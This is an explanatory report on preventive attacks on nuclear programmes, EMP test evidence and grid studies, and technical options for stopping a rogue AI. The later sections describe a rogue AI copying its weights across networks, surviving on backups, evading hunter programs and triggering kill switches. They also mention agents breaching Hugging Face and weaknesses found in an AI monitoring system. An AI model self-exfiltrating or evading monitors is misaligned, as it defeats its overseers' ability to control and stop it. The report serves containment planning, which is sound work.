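Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, explain that Israel's strikes on Iraq and Syria succeeded partly because each country had concentrated its nuclear work at one site. Across 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007, peacetime strikes caused modest delays. Wartime strikes were less effective because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. Attacks worked best when the target country was still far from having a bomb, but they are also hardest to justify at that stage because the danger is still speculative.

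### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. The United States and Israel almost certainly made it, though neither has admitted it. The plant's control network had no connection to the internet, so the worm probably arrived on a USB stick or a contractor's laptop. It searched for particular Siemens controllers and changed the speed of the centrifuges until some broke, while showing the operators normal readings. Iranian engineers apparently did not know for months that they were under attack.

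Iran removed about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, roughly a tenth of those installed, and Stuxnet is the most likely cause. American officials privately claimed that it delayed the programme by 18 months to two years. Sceptics think the delay was much shorter, because Iran's output of enriched uranium kept growing in 2010. The sceptics have better evidence, because international inspectors measured that output, while the officials' estimate depends on an assumption about how fast the programme would otherwise have grown. The officials also had reason to be proud of the operation, which may have biased their estimate.

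Horschig thinks Stuxnet backfired by encouraging Iran to press on with its nuclear programme. Iran also developed its own hacking forces, which the United States blamed for attacks on American banks from 2011. The worm spread beyond Natanz to around 100,000 computers in many countries, but did little harm because its makers had written it to act only on a particular arrangement of machines.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

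In January 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than press coverage implied, because Iran, though an autocracy, had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States. They also doubted that an attack would work, because Iran had spread its facilities around the country and might have hidden some. Israel and Iran fired missiles at each other's territory in 2024, and in June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites. The United States joined the attack nine days later, using its largest conventional bombs. Fuhrmann and Kreps's doubts that an attack would work have held up well.

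President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the enrichment plants. An early report by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at only a few months, according to Fortune (2025). The agency also found that Iran had moved much of its highly enriched uranium before the strikes (The Irish Times, *US intelligence report says strikes on Iran did not destroy two nuclear sites*, 2025). Before the strikes, American analysts had estimated that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. They later raised that estimate to up to a year, JNS (2026) reported.

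Israeli estimates of the delay are much longer. Ben-Yishai (2026), in *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain*, puts it at three to five years but concedes that the uranium remains. The two sides may be measuring different things, since rebuilding an enrichment industry takes years but making one crude bomb from uranium already close to weapons grade does not. The shorter estimate matters more to a government afraid of a single bomb.

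Israel also killed at least 14 nuclear scientists and openly took responsibility. Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops* describes nearly 100 cases since 1944 in which states captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to hold back a weapons programme. The article casts doubt on whether targeting scientists stops programmes, because Iran may have thousands of other experts and the killings can increase support for a bomb.

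The war that began on 28 February 2026 is weaker evidence about attacks on nuclear sites, because it also had other aims. American leaders gave different reasons for it, including setting back the nuclear programme and pre-empting an Iranian missile attack, according to Fortune (2026). The United States mostly avoided nuclear targets, though Israel hit several. Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters in May that, after two months, American intelligence agencies thought the time Iran would need to build a bomb had not changed. They wrote that setting the programme back much further might require destroying or removing Iran's uranium.

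The two sides signed a 14-point memorandum in June to end the war, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that inspections would go ahead. But fighting continued. *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) reported that by late August Iran was still disrupting shipping in the Strait of Hormuz and the war was depleting American military stocks. Trump was threatening to bomb a site under Pickaxe Mountain. Al-Monitor's *Iran's Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump's military options* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was hurrying to test weapons that might reach deeper than the bombs it had used the year before.

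Outsiders now know less about Iran's programme than they did before the bombing. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Iran was still keeping inspectors out of every site bombed in June 2025 and had not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. According to an August estimate in Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026), that uranium would be enough for up to ten bombs after further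 processing.

### The selection problem

States attack when they expect to succeed and to be able to bear the consequences. Israel bombed the one site on which Syria's weapons effort depended, but did not attack the nuclear programmes of countries it had never fought. The United States bombed Iraq and Iran, and decided against bombing the Soviet Union, China and North Korea. *Unfair fights*, a study of preventive conflict, found that war becomes more likely when the rising state starts out much weaker than its rival. We therefore cannot expect a strike on a strong country to go as the strikes on Iraq and Syria did, because leaders had already decided against many of the strikes that would have gone badly.

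The record is also biased in the other direction, making attacks look less effective than they would be against less determined leaders. Governments attack the programmes that frighten them most, and these may belong to the leaders most determined to have a bomb, who would try again after almost any attack. Sabotage that engineers mistook for accidental faults would also be missing from any dataset.

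The cases where governments considered an attack but rejected it give some evidence of what happens without one. China, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa all got the bomb. But China did not become as reckless with nuclear weapons as Kennedy had feared, and Fuhrmann and Kreps think such worries tend to be overblown. A strike on China in 1964 could have started a war over a danger that turned out to be smaller than expected.

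Whether an attack succeeded also depends on what the attacker wanted. RUSI's *Nuclear Facilities as Targets of Military Attack* explains that a state may try to eliminate a programme, slow it down or merely show its resolve. BESA Center's *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025) credits Israel with incapacitating all three programmes. The claim about Iran is hard to reconcile with the missing uranium or the second round of attacks.

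### What carries over to AI

Like the Syrian reactor, a large AI data centre is expensive, hard to hide and slow to replace. The attacks on data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 showed that they are also vulnerable. A state could probably delay a rival's AI research somewhat by bombing its main training sites. The Iraqi case suggests that the rival would then try harder and hide its work better, perhaps by dividing it among smaller sites or moving it underground.

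Stopping an AI system that is already running elsewhere would be harder. The closest parallel in this record to a copied model is Iran's enriched uranium. Iran had about 440 kilograms of its most enriched uranium in June 2025. The bombing wrecked the plants, but the material may have survived, and nobody outside Iran seems to know where it all is. Moving the uranium required containers and vehicles. A model's weights can cross a border over a network, so an attacker would be even less likely to know where all the copies were.

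Even a short delay might be valuable in an emergency. Disabling a hostile AI system's main data centre for a few hours might give engineers time to protect a power grid from it, even though a six-month delay made little difference to the long dispute over Iran. We can learn little about this from the nuclear cases, because none of the reactors was bombed to stop an attack already under way.

The leading AI developers are mostly in the United States and China, both of which have nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistics cover only targets without them. Fuhrmann mentions one attack on the nuclear site of a nuclear-armed state, when Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona plant during the 1991 war and missed. The Soviet Union and the United States both considered such attacks and held back. This is a reason to doubt that China would bomb an American data centre, or that the United States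 would bomb a Chinese one. But a leader who thought that an AI system was about to cut off a whole country's power and water might accept risks that Kennedy and Johnson did not.

Sabotage seems more likely than bombing between nuclear powers. Horschig describes Russian hackers targeting American nuclear laboratories in 2022, and alleged American interference with North Korean missile tests. The attacker can deny sabotage, and the victim can choose not to respond. But the makers of Stuxnet spent years preparing it for machines they had studied in detail. A government that had not already gained access to a particular data centre could hardly build something similar quickly. A hastily written worm might also spread much further than intended and do more harm than Stuxnet did.

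Fuhrmann calls it unthinkable that the United States would have attacked the nuclear facilities of Britain, its ally, in the early 1950s. If a rogue AI system were running in an allied country, a government would almost certainly ask its ally to turn the system off. A rival might also agree to such a request. In the nuclear cases the host government wanted to keep the facility, but a government that had lost control of an AI system might want to be rid of it, and could cut the power long before foreign aircraft arrived. The government that made the request would then have to decide whether to believe that every copy was gone, probably without inspectors on the ground.

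## Physical tests and models of electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion high above the ground would send an electromagnetic pulse through every power line, telephone exchange and computer within sight of it, whereas a bomb or a worm is aimed at a chosen target. Some people therefore see such an explosion as a last resort against an AI system that has spread too widely to bomb. Nobody has set one off since 1962, so evidence of its effects comes from the old tests, laboratory experiments on single pieces of equipment, and computer models. Experts who know this evidence still disagree about whether the power would be off for days or for a year.

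### How the pulse arises

Specialists divide the pulse into three parts, E1, E2 and E3, which differ mainly in how long they last. *Anthropogenic Space Weather* (Gombosi, Baker and colleagues, 2016) explains the physics of each.

E1 is over in about a microsecond. Gamma rays from the explosion strike molecules in the upper air and knock electrons loose. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these electrons, and because they all turn together, they act like the current in a huge radio antenna. They travel at about 94% of the speed of light, so they almost keep up with the waves they give off. As a result, waves emitted over 100 nanoseconds reach the ground less than 10 nanoseconds apart. This makes E1 very sharp, with an electric field that can reach tens of thousands of volts per metre. Wires pick up the surge and carry it into whatever is connected to them, often before an ordinary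 surge protector can react.

E2 comes from gamma rays that scatter in the air and arrive later. It lasts up to a second, is several hundred times weaker than E1 and resembles nearby lightning, which power companies already guard against. Gombosi and colleagues think the main risk is that E1 may have broken the lightning protection a moment earlier.

E3 lasts from seconds to minutes. The fireball pushes the Earth's magnetic field aside, and then hot, electrically charged air rises through the field and disturbs it again. The changing field drives currents through the ground and through any long conductor connected to it. E3's electric field is only tens of volts per kilometre, too weak to harm a laptop, but the voltage adds up along a long transmission line. At 35 volts per kilometre, a 200-kilometre line would pick up 7,000 volts. The resulting current is almost steady, which disrupts transformers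 built for alternating current. They heat up and strain the grid so much that the voltage across a whole region can collapse.

Solar storms have effects similar to those of E3. In March 1989 a storm blacked out Quebec for about nine hours and visibly damaged a transformer at a nuclear power station in New Jersey. That storm is the closest thing to a modern full-scale test of E3, although a solar storm lasts much longer than the pulse and has no E1 to damage electronics first.

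### Starfish Prime and the Honolulu streetlights

Late in the evening of 8 July 1962, Hawaiian time, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific, near Johnston Atoll. The test was called Starfish Prime. It lit up the sky over Honolulu, more than 1,400 kilometres away, and some of the city's streetlights went out.

*Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?* (Vittitoe, 1989) examined whether the pulse was responsible. About 30 strings of lights had failed, roughly 1% of the lights at the time. The city would normally lose about four strings in a severe storm. The lamps survived, but small lead fuses failed on the transformers that fed some of the loops. Workers could often repair a fuse by filing down the lead and putting it back.

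Vittitoe, of Sandia National Laboratories, reconstructed one of the failed streetlight loops. He calculated that the electromagnetic pulse (EMP) put about 950 volts across its fuse, which would have broken down at 1,000 to 1,200 volts. The ordinary supply voltage could have made up the difference. The wires also ran in a direction that let the voltage build up. He concluded that the pulse did put out the lights, but only just. The estimate was sensitive to his assumptions, and *Did high-altitude EMP cause the Hawaiian streetlight incident*, a conference version from 1988, had put the voltages beyond the threshold for damage.

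A microwave telephone link between Kauai and the other islands also failed, perhaps because its station lost power. Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report* adds that burglar alarms went off. Telephones, radio and television otherwise kept working, and the electric company reported no broken power lines.

People who fear a pulse and people who think the danger is exaggerated both often cite the Honolulu streetlights, and both can find support in Vittitoe's analysis. But Hawaii was a mild test. Vittitoe estimated that the field peaked at about 5,600 volts per metre in Honolulu, whereas engineers now test equipment at 25,000 to 50,000. The islands also had no transmission lines hundreds of kilometres long, so the test provided very little evidence about E3.

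### The Soviet tests over Kazakhstan

In October and November 1962 the Soviet Union exploded three 300-kiloton bombs high over Kazakhstan. Russian scientists described the resulting damage publicly only after the Cold War. By their account, the test on 22 October sent a current of about 2,500 amperes through a 570-kilometre telephone line and blew all its fuses. It also shut down a buried power cable about 1,000 kilometres long and started a fire that destroyed a power station at Karaganda.

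These reports are more worrying than the ones from Hawaii, and the buried cable is especially informative. Soil protects a cable fairly well from E1, so E3 is the likely cause, and modern grids have many lines of that length. The telephone line is also fairly good evidence because somebody measured the current. The power station is weaker evidence, since outsiders have seen little documentation of how the fire began or whether the equipment was already faulty.

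### Satellites and the test ban

The most lasting damage in 1962 was in space, and it came from trapped radiation rather than the pulse. Starfish Prime left a belt of fast electrons in the Earth's magnetic field, and satellites flew through it repeatedly. Two American satellites, TRAAC and Transit-4B, lost 17 to 18% of their solar power in the eight months before the test and another 22% within four weeks after it. Both stopped transmitting in August. Ariel-1, a joint British and American satellite, developed power problems within five days of the test. Telstar-1, the first commercial communications satellite, was launched the day after the explosion and failed the following February.

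The Stimson Center lists at least six satellites as damaged. Gombosi and colleagues found no concrete report of damage to one of them, the Soviet Kosmos-5, and no documented link between the new belt and the failure of another, Injun I. The other four cases are well supported. Some of the electrons remained in the belt more than two years later. Gombosi and colleagues expect that a similar explosion today would affect a "staggering" number of spacecraft. Thousands more satellites have gone into orbit since they wrote that.

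President Kennedy had wanted a test ban before he approved Starfish Prime. According to the Stimson Center, he gave in to advisers who wanted a show of strength after the Soviet Union broke a three-year pause in testing. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. France and China did not sign, but neither has tested a weapon as high as Starfish Prime. Since then, researchers have had to make pulses with electrical generators, which can expose a relay, a vehicle or a small building, but not a city.

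### How far 1962 can stand for today

The electronics of 1962 are a poor guide to modern ones. A modern chip works at a much lower voltage than a vacuum tube, so a smaller surge can ruin it, and pumps, cars and power stations now contain chips. Grid operators have also replaced many of their mechanical relays, which detect a fault and disconnect the line, with digital ones. The American grid has more than a million digital relays.

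Some changes have made equipment less vulnerable. Telephone companies have replaced a great deal of copper wire with optical fibre, which does not pick up the pulse. Gombosi and colleagues think most mobile phones would survive, because they are small and already shielded against interference, but that the network they depend on would not. Honolulu has since replaced almost all of the lighting circuits that failed. We therefore can't use the 1% figure to estimate what share of modern devices would fail.

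The evidence on E3 is less outdated. Transformers and long lines still work on the same principles, and grids have become larger and more closely connected.

### Years of darkness or a regional blackout

Congress set up a commission on the threat from electromagnetic pulse in 2001. It had equipment tested in simulators, modelled how failures might spread between industries and studied the Soviet data. The EMP Commission's *Critical National Infrastructures* (2008) warned that one attack could shut down a large part of the American grid almost instantly and that the collapse could spread beyond the exposed area. Some of the equipment a utility might need to replace took up to a year to obtain even in normal times. The commission's *Assessing the Threat from Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP)* (2018) went further, describing a nationwide blackout that "could plausibly last a year or longer" and might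 kill a large fraction of the population through hunger, disease and social collapse.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which power companies fund, reached a much milder conclusion in April 2019 after three years of research with more than 60 American utilities. *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (Horton, 2019) describes the method. For E1, the researchers injected surges into digital relays and exposed them to simulated pulses to find out how much they could withstand. They then modelled the voltage that substation cables would pick up, and counted a relay as lost if that voltage exceeded its limit. For E3, they modelled attacks on 11 places in the United States.

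EPRI estimated that E1 would damage or disrupt relays at about 5% of transmission line ends in its main scenario and about 15% in a stronger one. E3 could black out a region. An earlier EPRI study estimated that the affected area would cover several states or more, but found no nationwide collapse in any scenario.

| | EMP Commission | EPRI |
|---|---|---|
| What it examined | The grid and the industries that depend on it | High-voltage transmission only |
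| Peak strength of E3 | 85 volts per kilometre, scaled from two Soviet tests | 35 volts per kilometre, from a Los Alamos model |
| Surge that upset relays | 3,000 to 5,000 volts | 15,000 to 80,000 volts |
| Large transformers | Could take a year to replace | Widespread damage unlikely |
| Length of the blackout | Possibly a year or longer | Similar to other large blackouts, if utilities protect their electronics |

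The most detailed criticism of the EPRI study is OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019), written by participants in a task force of military, government and industry experts. They praised the relay tests but thought the scenarios too mild. They objected that EPRI had left out power stations, local distribution and the communications a grid depends on. They also objected that EPRI had not named the relays it tested, so nobody could tell why they withstood several times the voltage that had upset the Commission's relays. Another objection was that EPRI had ignored Soviet measurements in favour of a model with less than half the field strength. Some of them suspected that EPRI tends to reach conclusions that suit the companies that fund it.

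Several of these points are fair, and EPRI accepted the one about scope. In EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, Horton said he did not want people to conclude that EPRI had "solved the HEMP problem", because a pulse would hit everything. The dispute over field strength is harder to judge. Physicists had to scale up real measurements to get the Commission's figure, so it depends on a model too. It is also a peak value. An engineer designing protection should plan for the peak, but it is a poor guide to what most of a grid would experience.

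The task force's best argument is about how failures spread. In 2003, a few overgrown trees touching power lines set off a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada. EPRI modelled thousands of relays failing at once in the same grid, yet predicted only about 40% as much lost load as in 2003, which looks optimistic. But most people had their power back within two days in 2003, because little equipment was damaged. The comparison is therefore a good reason to expect a pulse to cause a wider blackout than EPRI predicted, but not to expect the blackout to last a year.

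A very long blackout would require the loss of many large transformers. EPRI expects few losses, because E3 would end before most transformers overheated. The task force replied that EPRI had not done enough field tests to be sure. The Commission had not settled the matter either, since it recommended testing large transformers until they failed. It supported its estimate of a year or longer by citing a paper on satellites, *Collateral Damage to Satellites from an EMP Attack* (Conrad, Gurtman et al., 2010), rather than a study of power grids. The Commission's warning is best read as a description of what might happen if the transformers failed.

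An even more extreme claim, that up to 90% of Americans would die within a year, has circulated widely. Horton told Utility Dive that EPRI's research "didn't show that". This is true, but EPRI studied relays and transformers and did not try to estimate deaths.

EPRI's reassurance about recovery also depends on utilities first protecting their substations from E1. Without that protection, EPRI found, damaged electronics could seriously slow the return of power. EPRI's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Hardening Pilot Projects* reported in November 2020 that utilities were trying out such protection at 19 substations, out of tens of thousands in the United States, and had finished the work at one.

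Newer research has not ended the argument. *Measuring and Analyzing Effects of HEMP Simulation on Synthetic Power Grids* (2023) simulated pulses on invented but realistic grids to look for simple measurements that would predict how severely a pulse would affect a grid.

Sandia, Los Alamos, Texas A&M University and a federal power agency are developing a larger model. *Development of Bayesian Component Failure Models in E1 HEMP Grid Analysis* (2024) describes their work to estimate how likely each type of component is to fail at a given voltage, so that the model can add up the failures across a grid. The paper, published five years after EPRI's study, says that the vulnerability of the American grid "is not well known".

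### Microwave weapons and carbon fibres

Armed forces can also disable electronics or cut off power without a nuclear explosion. A high-power microwave weapon emits a burst of radio energy that disrupts or burns out nearby circuits. In a 2012 test in Utah, a missile Boeing had built for the US Air Force knocked out computers in several buildings as it flew past. Microwave weapons have a short range, and their effect depends on the building and its contents. The Congressional Research Service's *High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and High Power Microwave (HPM) Devices* discusses how likely terrorists were to attempt an attack on this smaller scale.

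Carbon-fibre munitions have a longer record in war. They scatter fine conducting threads over outdoor electrical equipment, causing it to short-circuit and shut down. The United States used them against Iraq's grid at the start of the 1991 Gulf War. Its aircraft also bombed power stations, and months after the war Iraq was still generating only a fraction of the electricity it had before. Because the two kinds of attack came together, we can't tell how quickly Iraq would have recovered from the fibres alone.

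Serbia is a clearer case. On 2 May 1999, NATO aircraft dropped carbon-fibre munitions on several sites, and about 70% of the country lost power. Engineers cleared the fibres and restored most of the supply within about a day. NATO repeated the attack a few days later, then switched to explosives later that month, which did more lasting damage.

A one-day blackout would do little to stop an AI system, because large data centres commonly keep enough diesel to run for longer than that.

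### What this means for data centres

None of these tests or studies exposed a working data centre to a nuclear pulse, so any forecast has to start from tests of similar equipment. The relays EPRI tested withstood the pulse in the air better than the researchers had expected, but the surges that came in along cables were worse than expected. Of the substation buildings EPRI tested, those with metal on all six sides did best and protected the relays inside adequately. A data centre with metal walls and optical-fibre connections might therefore do fairly well, while one with long, unprotected power and control cables might lose its cooling or power supply even if most servers survived. Some operators already sell space in buildings shielded against a pulse.

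The EMP Commission warned that backup power is also vulnerable, including emergency generators and the batteries that bridge short interruptions. If these failed, the servers would stop, but the model's weights might still be intact on the drives. Equipment that is switched off is harder to damage, according to Gombosi and colleagues, so a spare copy in storage could outlast the machines that were running. Copies beyond the horizon of every explosion would escape the pulse altogether.

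More laboratory tests could answer some of the open questions. Engineers could expose a row of servers to a simulated pulse, or test a large transformer until it failed, as the Commission wanted. But they could not test a whole country, where the length of a blackout would depend on how thousands of faults combined and on whether repair crews had fuel, spare parts and working telephones. Arms Control Wonk (2011) argued that an enemy planning an attack could not know beforehand how far the failures would spread. A government using a pulse over its own territory against an AI system would be equally unsure how much of the country it would black out, and for how long.

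## Technical assessments of last-resort responses to a rogue AI

Before exploding a nuclear weapon above its own cities, a government would want to know whether the electromagnetic pulse would stop the machines running a rogue AI. In his November 2025 paper for RAND, Vermeer examined this question for the pulse and for two other drastic measures, a worldwide internet shutdown and AI systems built to attack the rogue one. He said in Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering whether they would work.

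The AI in Vermeer's scenario has spread around the world or is about to, can keep running without human maintainers, and poses an imminent and catastrophic danger to people or to the US government. He considered only responses that might reach the whole world and that the United States could carry out quickly and alone. This ruled out cutting power to particular data centres, as well as trying to deter or persuade the AI. He looked briefly at air strikes and microwave weapons but dropped them because neither would be easy to use globally. His analysis therefore covers the most drastic options in the worst case, and is much less useful for judging responses to an AI that still runs in only a few buildings.

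### How many explosions a pulse would take

Vermeer focused on E1, the very short first part of the pulse, because it does the most damage to electronics. Its electric field can reach about 50,000 volts per metre at the ground, and a more powerful bomb does not raise it much further. At that strength, a wire one centimetre long picks up 500 volts, which may be enough to destroy a small component.

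A bomb that explodes higher up affects a larger area, but more weakly. It has to go off below about 100 kilometres, a quarter of the height of Starfish Prime, to produce the peak field. The pulse could still reach more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area would get less than half the peak field. Only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of South Korea, would get more than three-quarters of the peak.

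The contiguous United States covers about 8 million square kilometres, so if each explosion affected 100,000 square kilometres, covering the country would take 80 explosions. Vermeer estimates 50 to 100. The upper end is more realistic, because the affected areas would have to overlap to leave no gaps. Even with perfect circles in the most efficient arrangement, overlap would raise the number by about 21%, from 80 to 97.

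Vermeer supposed, only as an illustration, that strong fields over a tenth of the Earth's land would be enough for a worldwide attack. That is about 15 million square kilometres, which would take 150 explosions if each covered 100,000 square kilometres. Covering all the land would take about 1,500, nearly as many as the 1,550 deployed strategic warheads that New START allowed the United States.

These numbers are rough. Vermeer read the areas off a graph in a 2010 study of E1 and the American power grid, and the total would fall sharply if weaker fields did enough damage. The explosions also couldn't all happen at once, because the upper atmosphere needs time to recover before it can produce another strong pulse. Vermeer does not know how long that takes. An AI with copies in places not yet hit could use the delay to prepare.

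### Four conditions for a useful pulse

Vermeer thinks an electromagnetic pulse would be a workable response only if electronics failed despite their shielding, the United States had enough suitable weapons, the pulse hurt the AI more than it hurt people, and other nuclear powers held their fire.

Nobody can be sure that an electromagnetic pulse would disable the electronics until a real one is set off. A building with metal siding and no windows reduces the field to about a tenth, so 50,000 volts per metre outside becomes 5,000 inside. That is slightly less than Vittitoe's estimate of the field in Honolulu in 1962, where most things kept working. Modern chips are more delicate, but many large data centres have thick walls and few windows, so their servers might survive better than home computers.

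Vermeer treats damage to the power grid mainly as harm to people, although he notes that it could also deprive the AI of electricity. Judging from the 1962 tests, a pulse would probably be better at cutting off power than at destroying servers, so homes across the country could lose electricity while the AI kept running on backup generators.

Having enough weapons is probably the easiest condition to meet. Vermeer assumes that the United States has, or could acquire, enough warheads and missiles to hit a limited set of targets, such as all the data centres in one country. But a government with an accurate list of the AI's locations would have better options than an electromagnetic pulse.

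Comparing harm to the AI with harm to people is harder. A pulse would damage the computers, telephones and electricity supply that people would need to deal with whatever was left of the AI. Vermeer points out that the AI might come back from backups or control shielded robots. A few surviving copies might not be dangerous immediately, since they might have little hardware to run on, but they would face a society struggling to supply food and water.

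The risk of nuclear war is the most serious objection because it does not depend on uncertain engineering. Dozens of missiles heading towards other countries would look like the start of a nuclear attack. Vermeer thinks that even friendly nuclear powers might retaliate unless they had a credible explanation beforehand. A hotline message could help, but the Russian or Chinese leader would have only minutes to decide whether to believe it, and might suspect that the AI had sent it. The United States could reduce this risk by exploding weapons only above its own territory, but that would not affect copies of the AI in Asia or Europe.

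Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold, especially if the effect had to be global. The conditions also conflict. More explosions would destroy more of the AI's hardware, but would also do more harm to people and make retaliation more likely.

### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would be meant to keep an AI from copying itself to new machines and to stop existing copies from working together. Vermeer considered three targets: the routing system, which directs traffic between large networks; the domain name system, which turns a website's name into a numerical address; and the physical internet, including undersea cables and the exchange points where networks connect.

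The United States does not control enough of any of these. Many of the companies that run the largest networks are foreign, and Washington would need nearly all the companies to cooperate at the same time. The domain name system is more concentrated. Twelve organisations run its main servers, nine of them based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer therefore thinks it might be the more practical target, but computers elsewhere keep copies of the records and could go on using them for a while. A capable AI could also do without domain names, which exist because people find numerical addresses hard to remember.

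Cutting physical connections would be more thorough, but Vermeer thinks nobody could disconnect everything in time, even with international help. He cites counts of more than 1,000 internet exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Satellites and the private networks of large technology companies provide further routes.

A government can do much more within its own borders. In January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt ordered its internet providers to disconnect, and most of the country was offline within hours. The shutdown lasted about five days, but it was incomplete. One provider stayed online for the first few days, and some Egyptians used dial-up modems to connect through providers abroad. An AI that was good at breaking into networks would probably find ways around a shutdown too.

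An incomplete shutdown could still be useful, as Gruetzemacher argues in reply to Vermeer, though he expects that the AI would probably go on spreading. Slower connections would hinder copying more than communication between existing copies, because a model's weights are much larger than a message. One terabyte of weights, for example, would take a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second, but more than nine days at ten megabits per second. A short instruction to a running copy would still arrive almost immediately.

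The harm to people would depend heavily on how long the shutdown lasted. Vermeer also stresses that a shutdown would only contain the AI, so people would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organise that work without the internet.

### Sending AI after a rogue AI

Vermeer's third option is to release other AI programs to fight the rogue one. He describes two kinds. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue AI and delete it.

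Both would have to break into computers and stay there. Vermeer reasonably assumes that if a rogue AI could do this, its opponents could build a program that could too. The July agents' intrusion at Hugging Face makes that assumption more plausible than when he wrote. It is less clear that these programs would defeat the rogue AI, which would be changing its behaviour to avoid or destroy them.

A hunter would also have to stay under human control, which Vermeer suspects might make it ineffective. The rogue AI could act faster than a hunter that had to wait for permission before each step, but if the hunter could act freely, its makers would have released a second powerful system that they might not be able to stop. He suggests building a kill switch into digital vermin, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

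The hunter's makers could give it whole data centres to run on, a large advantage over a rogue AI that might have only the machines it could steal. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the limits that people placed on the hunter. He calls AI tools highly speculative but considers them more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown.

Welchia, a worm released in 2003, is a small precedent from ordinary software. It removed another worm, Blaster, and installed the Microsoft update that kept Blaster out. Its author programmed it to delete itself in 2004, but it produced so much traffic searching for machines that it disrupted networks, including the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet. Welchia did roughly what its author wanted and still caused harm, and it was far simpler than anything Vermeer considers.

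Vermeer suggests using AI tools first, then network measures to limit the rogue AI's spread, and an electromagnetic pulse only if everything else has failed. Combining the three would be better than relying on one, but they could interfere with each other. A hunter AI needs working networks to reach infected machines, and a pulse might destroy the data centres that gave the hunter its advantage.

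### Why local measures are better when the target is known

Vermeer only briefly mentions the main alternative, which is to cut the power to a group of data centres or to a region. This would avoid most of the damage a pulse would do, but authorities would have to know which machines the AI was using. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls shutting down an AI confined to data centres "relatively technically straightforward". The paper lists finding the hardware as a separate task, which may be harder.

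| Measure | When it could work | Main reason it could fail | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off machines inside a data centre | Someone knows where the AI is and can get in | Copies are running elsewhere | Mostly limited to the centre's customers |
| Cut a data centre's grid supply | The same, and its backup power also stops | Generators keep it running | Small, if engineers can isolate the site |
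| Shut down the internet | The AI depends on a few routes | Other routes, foreign owners | Very large |
| Release a hunter AI | It can beat the rogue AI and stay under control | It loses, or people lose control of it | Unknown |
| Set off pulses | All four of Vermeer's conditions hold | Shielding, surviving copies, nuclear retaliation | Catastrophic |

Local action is also easier to check and to undo. An engineer can walk through a building to see whether the servers are off, and can turn them back on if the alarm was false. After a pulse, nobody could easily tell which machines had survived or restore the others. A pulse is therefore a poor choice when the government knows where the AI is. Without that knowledge, using one is risky because the government has to guess where to aim.

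Cutting off the grid supply would not shut down a data centre while its backup generators were running. During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to switch to backup generators so that homes could have more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). The order assumed that the data centres could keep working without the grid. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, data centres continued on generators, while many people lost mobile service as the batteries at phone masts ran down. A regional power cut aimed at an AI could likewise disrupt services for the public before it stopped the AI.

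Local measures can target much less than a whole building. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji explain that an order could disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and block one network address or many. They want officials to look for the least disruptive action that would end the incident, and to know who can carry it out and how to contact them. Axios describes a product from the software firm MuleSoft that can stop a single request, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials an agent needs. This could be enough to stop a misbehaving office assistant, but not an agent with stolen credentials that the company didn't know about.

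Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately capable AI on identifiable hardware that its developer cannot turn off. They exclude systems that can move to new machines faster than people can detect them and issue an order. A power cut could contain an AI that is able to copy itself only if people noticed it, decided and acted before it did so.

Companies have begun to shorten their response times. According to Axios, OpenAI now has an AI monitor that alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face. A pause within 30 minutes would be fast enough to interrupt the two-hour transfer in the earlier example. But at 100 gigabits per second,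 which large data centres can reach, the same file would take 80 seconds. A company could gain time by limiting how quickly data can leave its network.

A fast response also depends on detecting the problem. Axios reported that the research nonprofit METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic has fixed. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. In that case, local measures would lose most of their advantage.

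### Gruetzemacher's classes of containment

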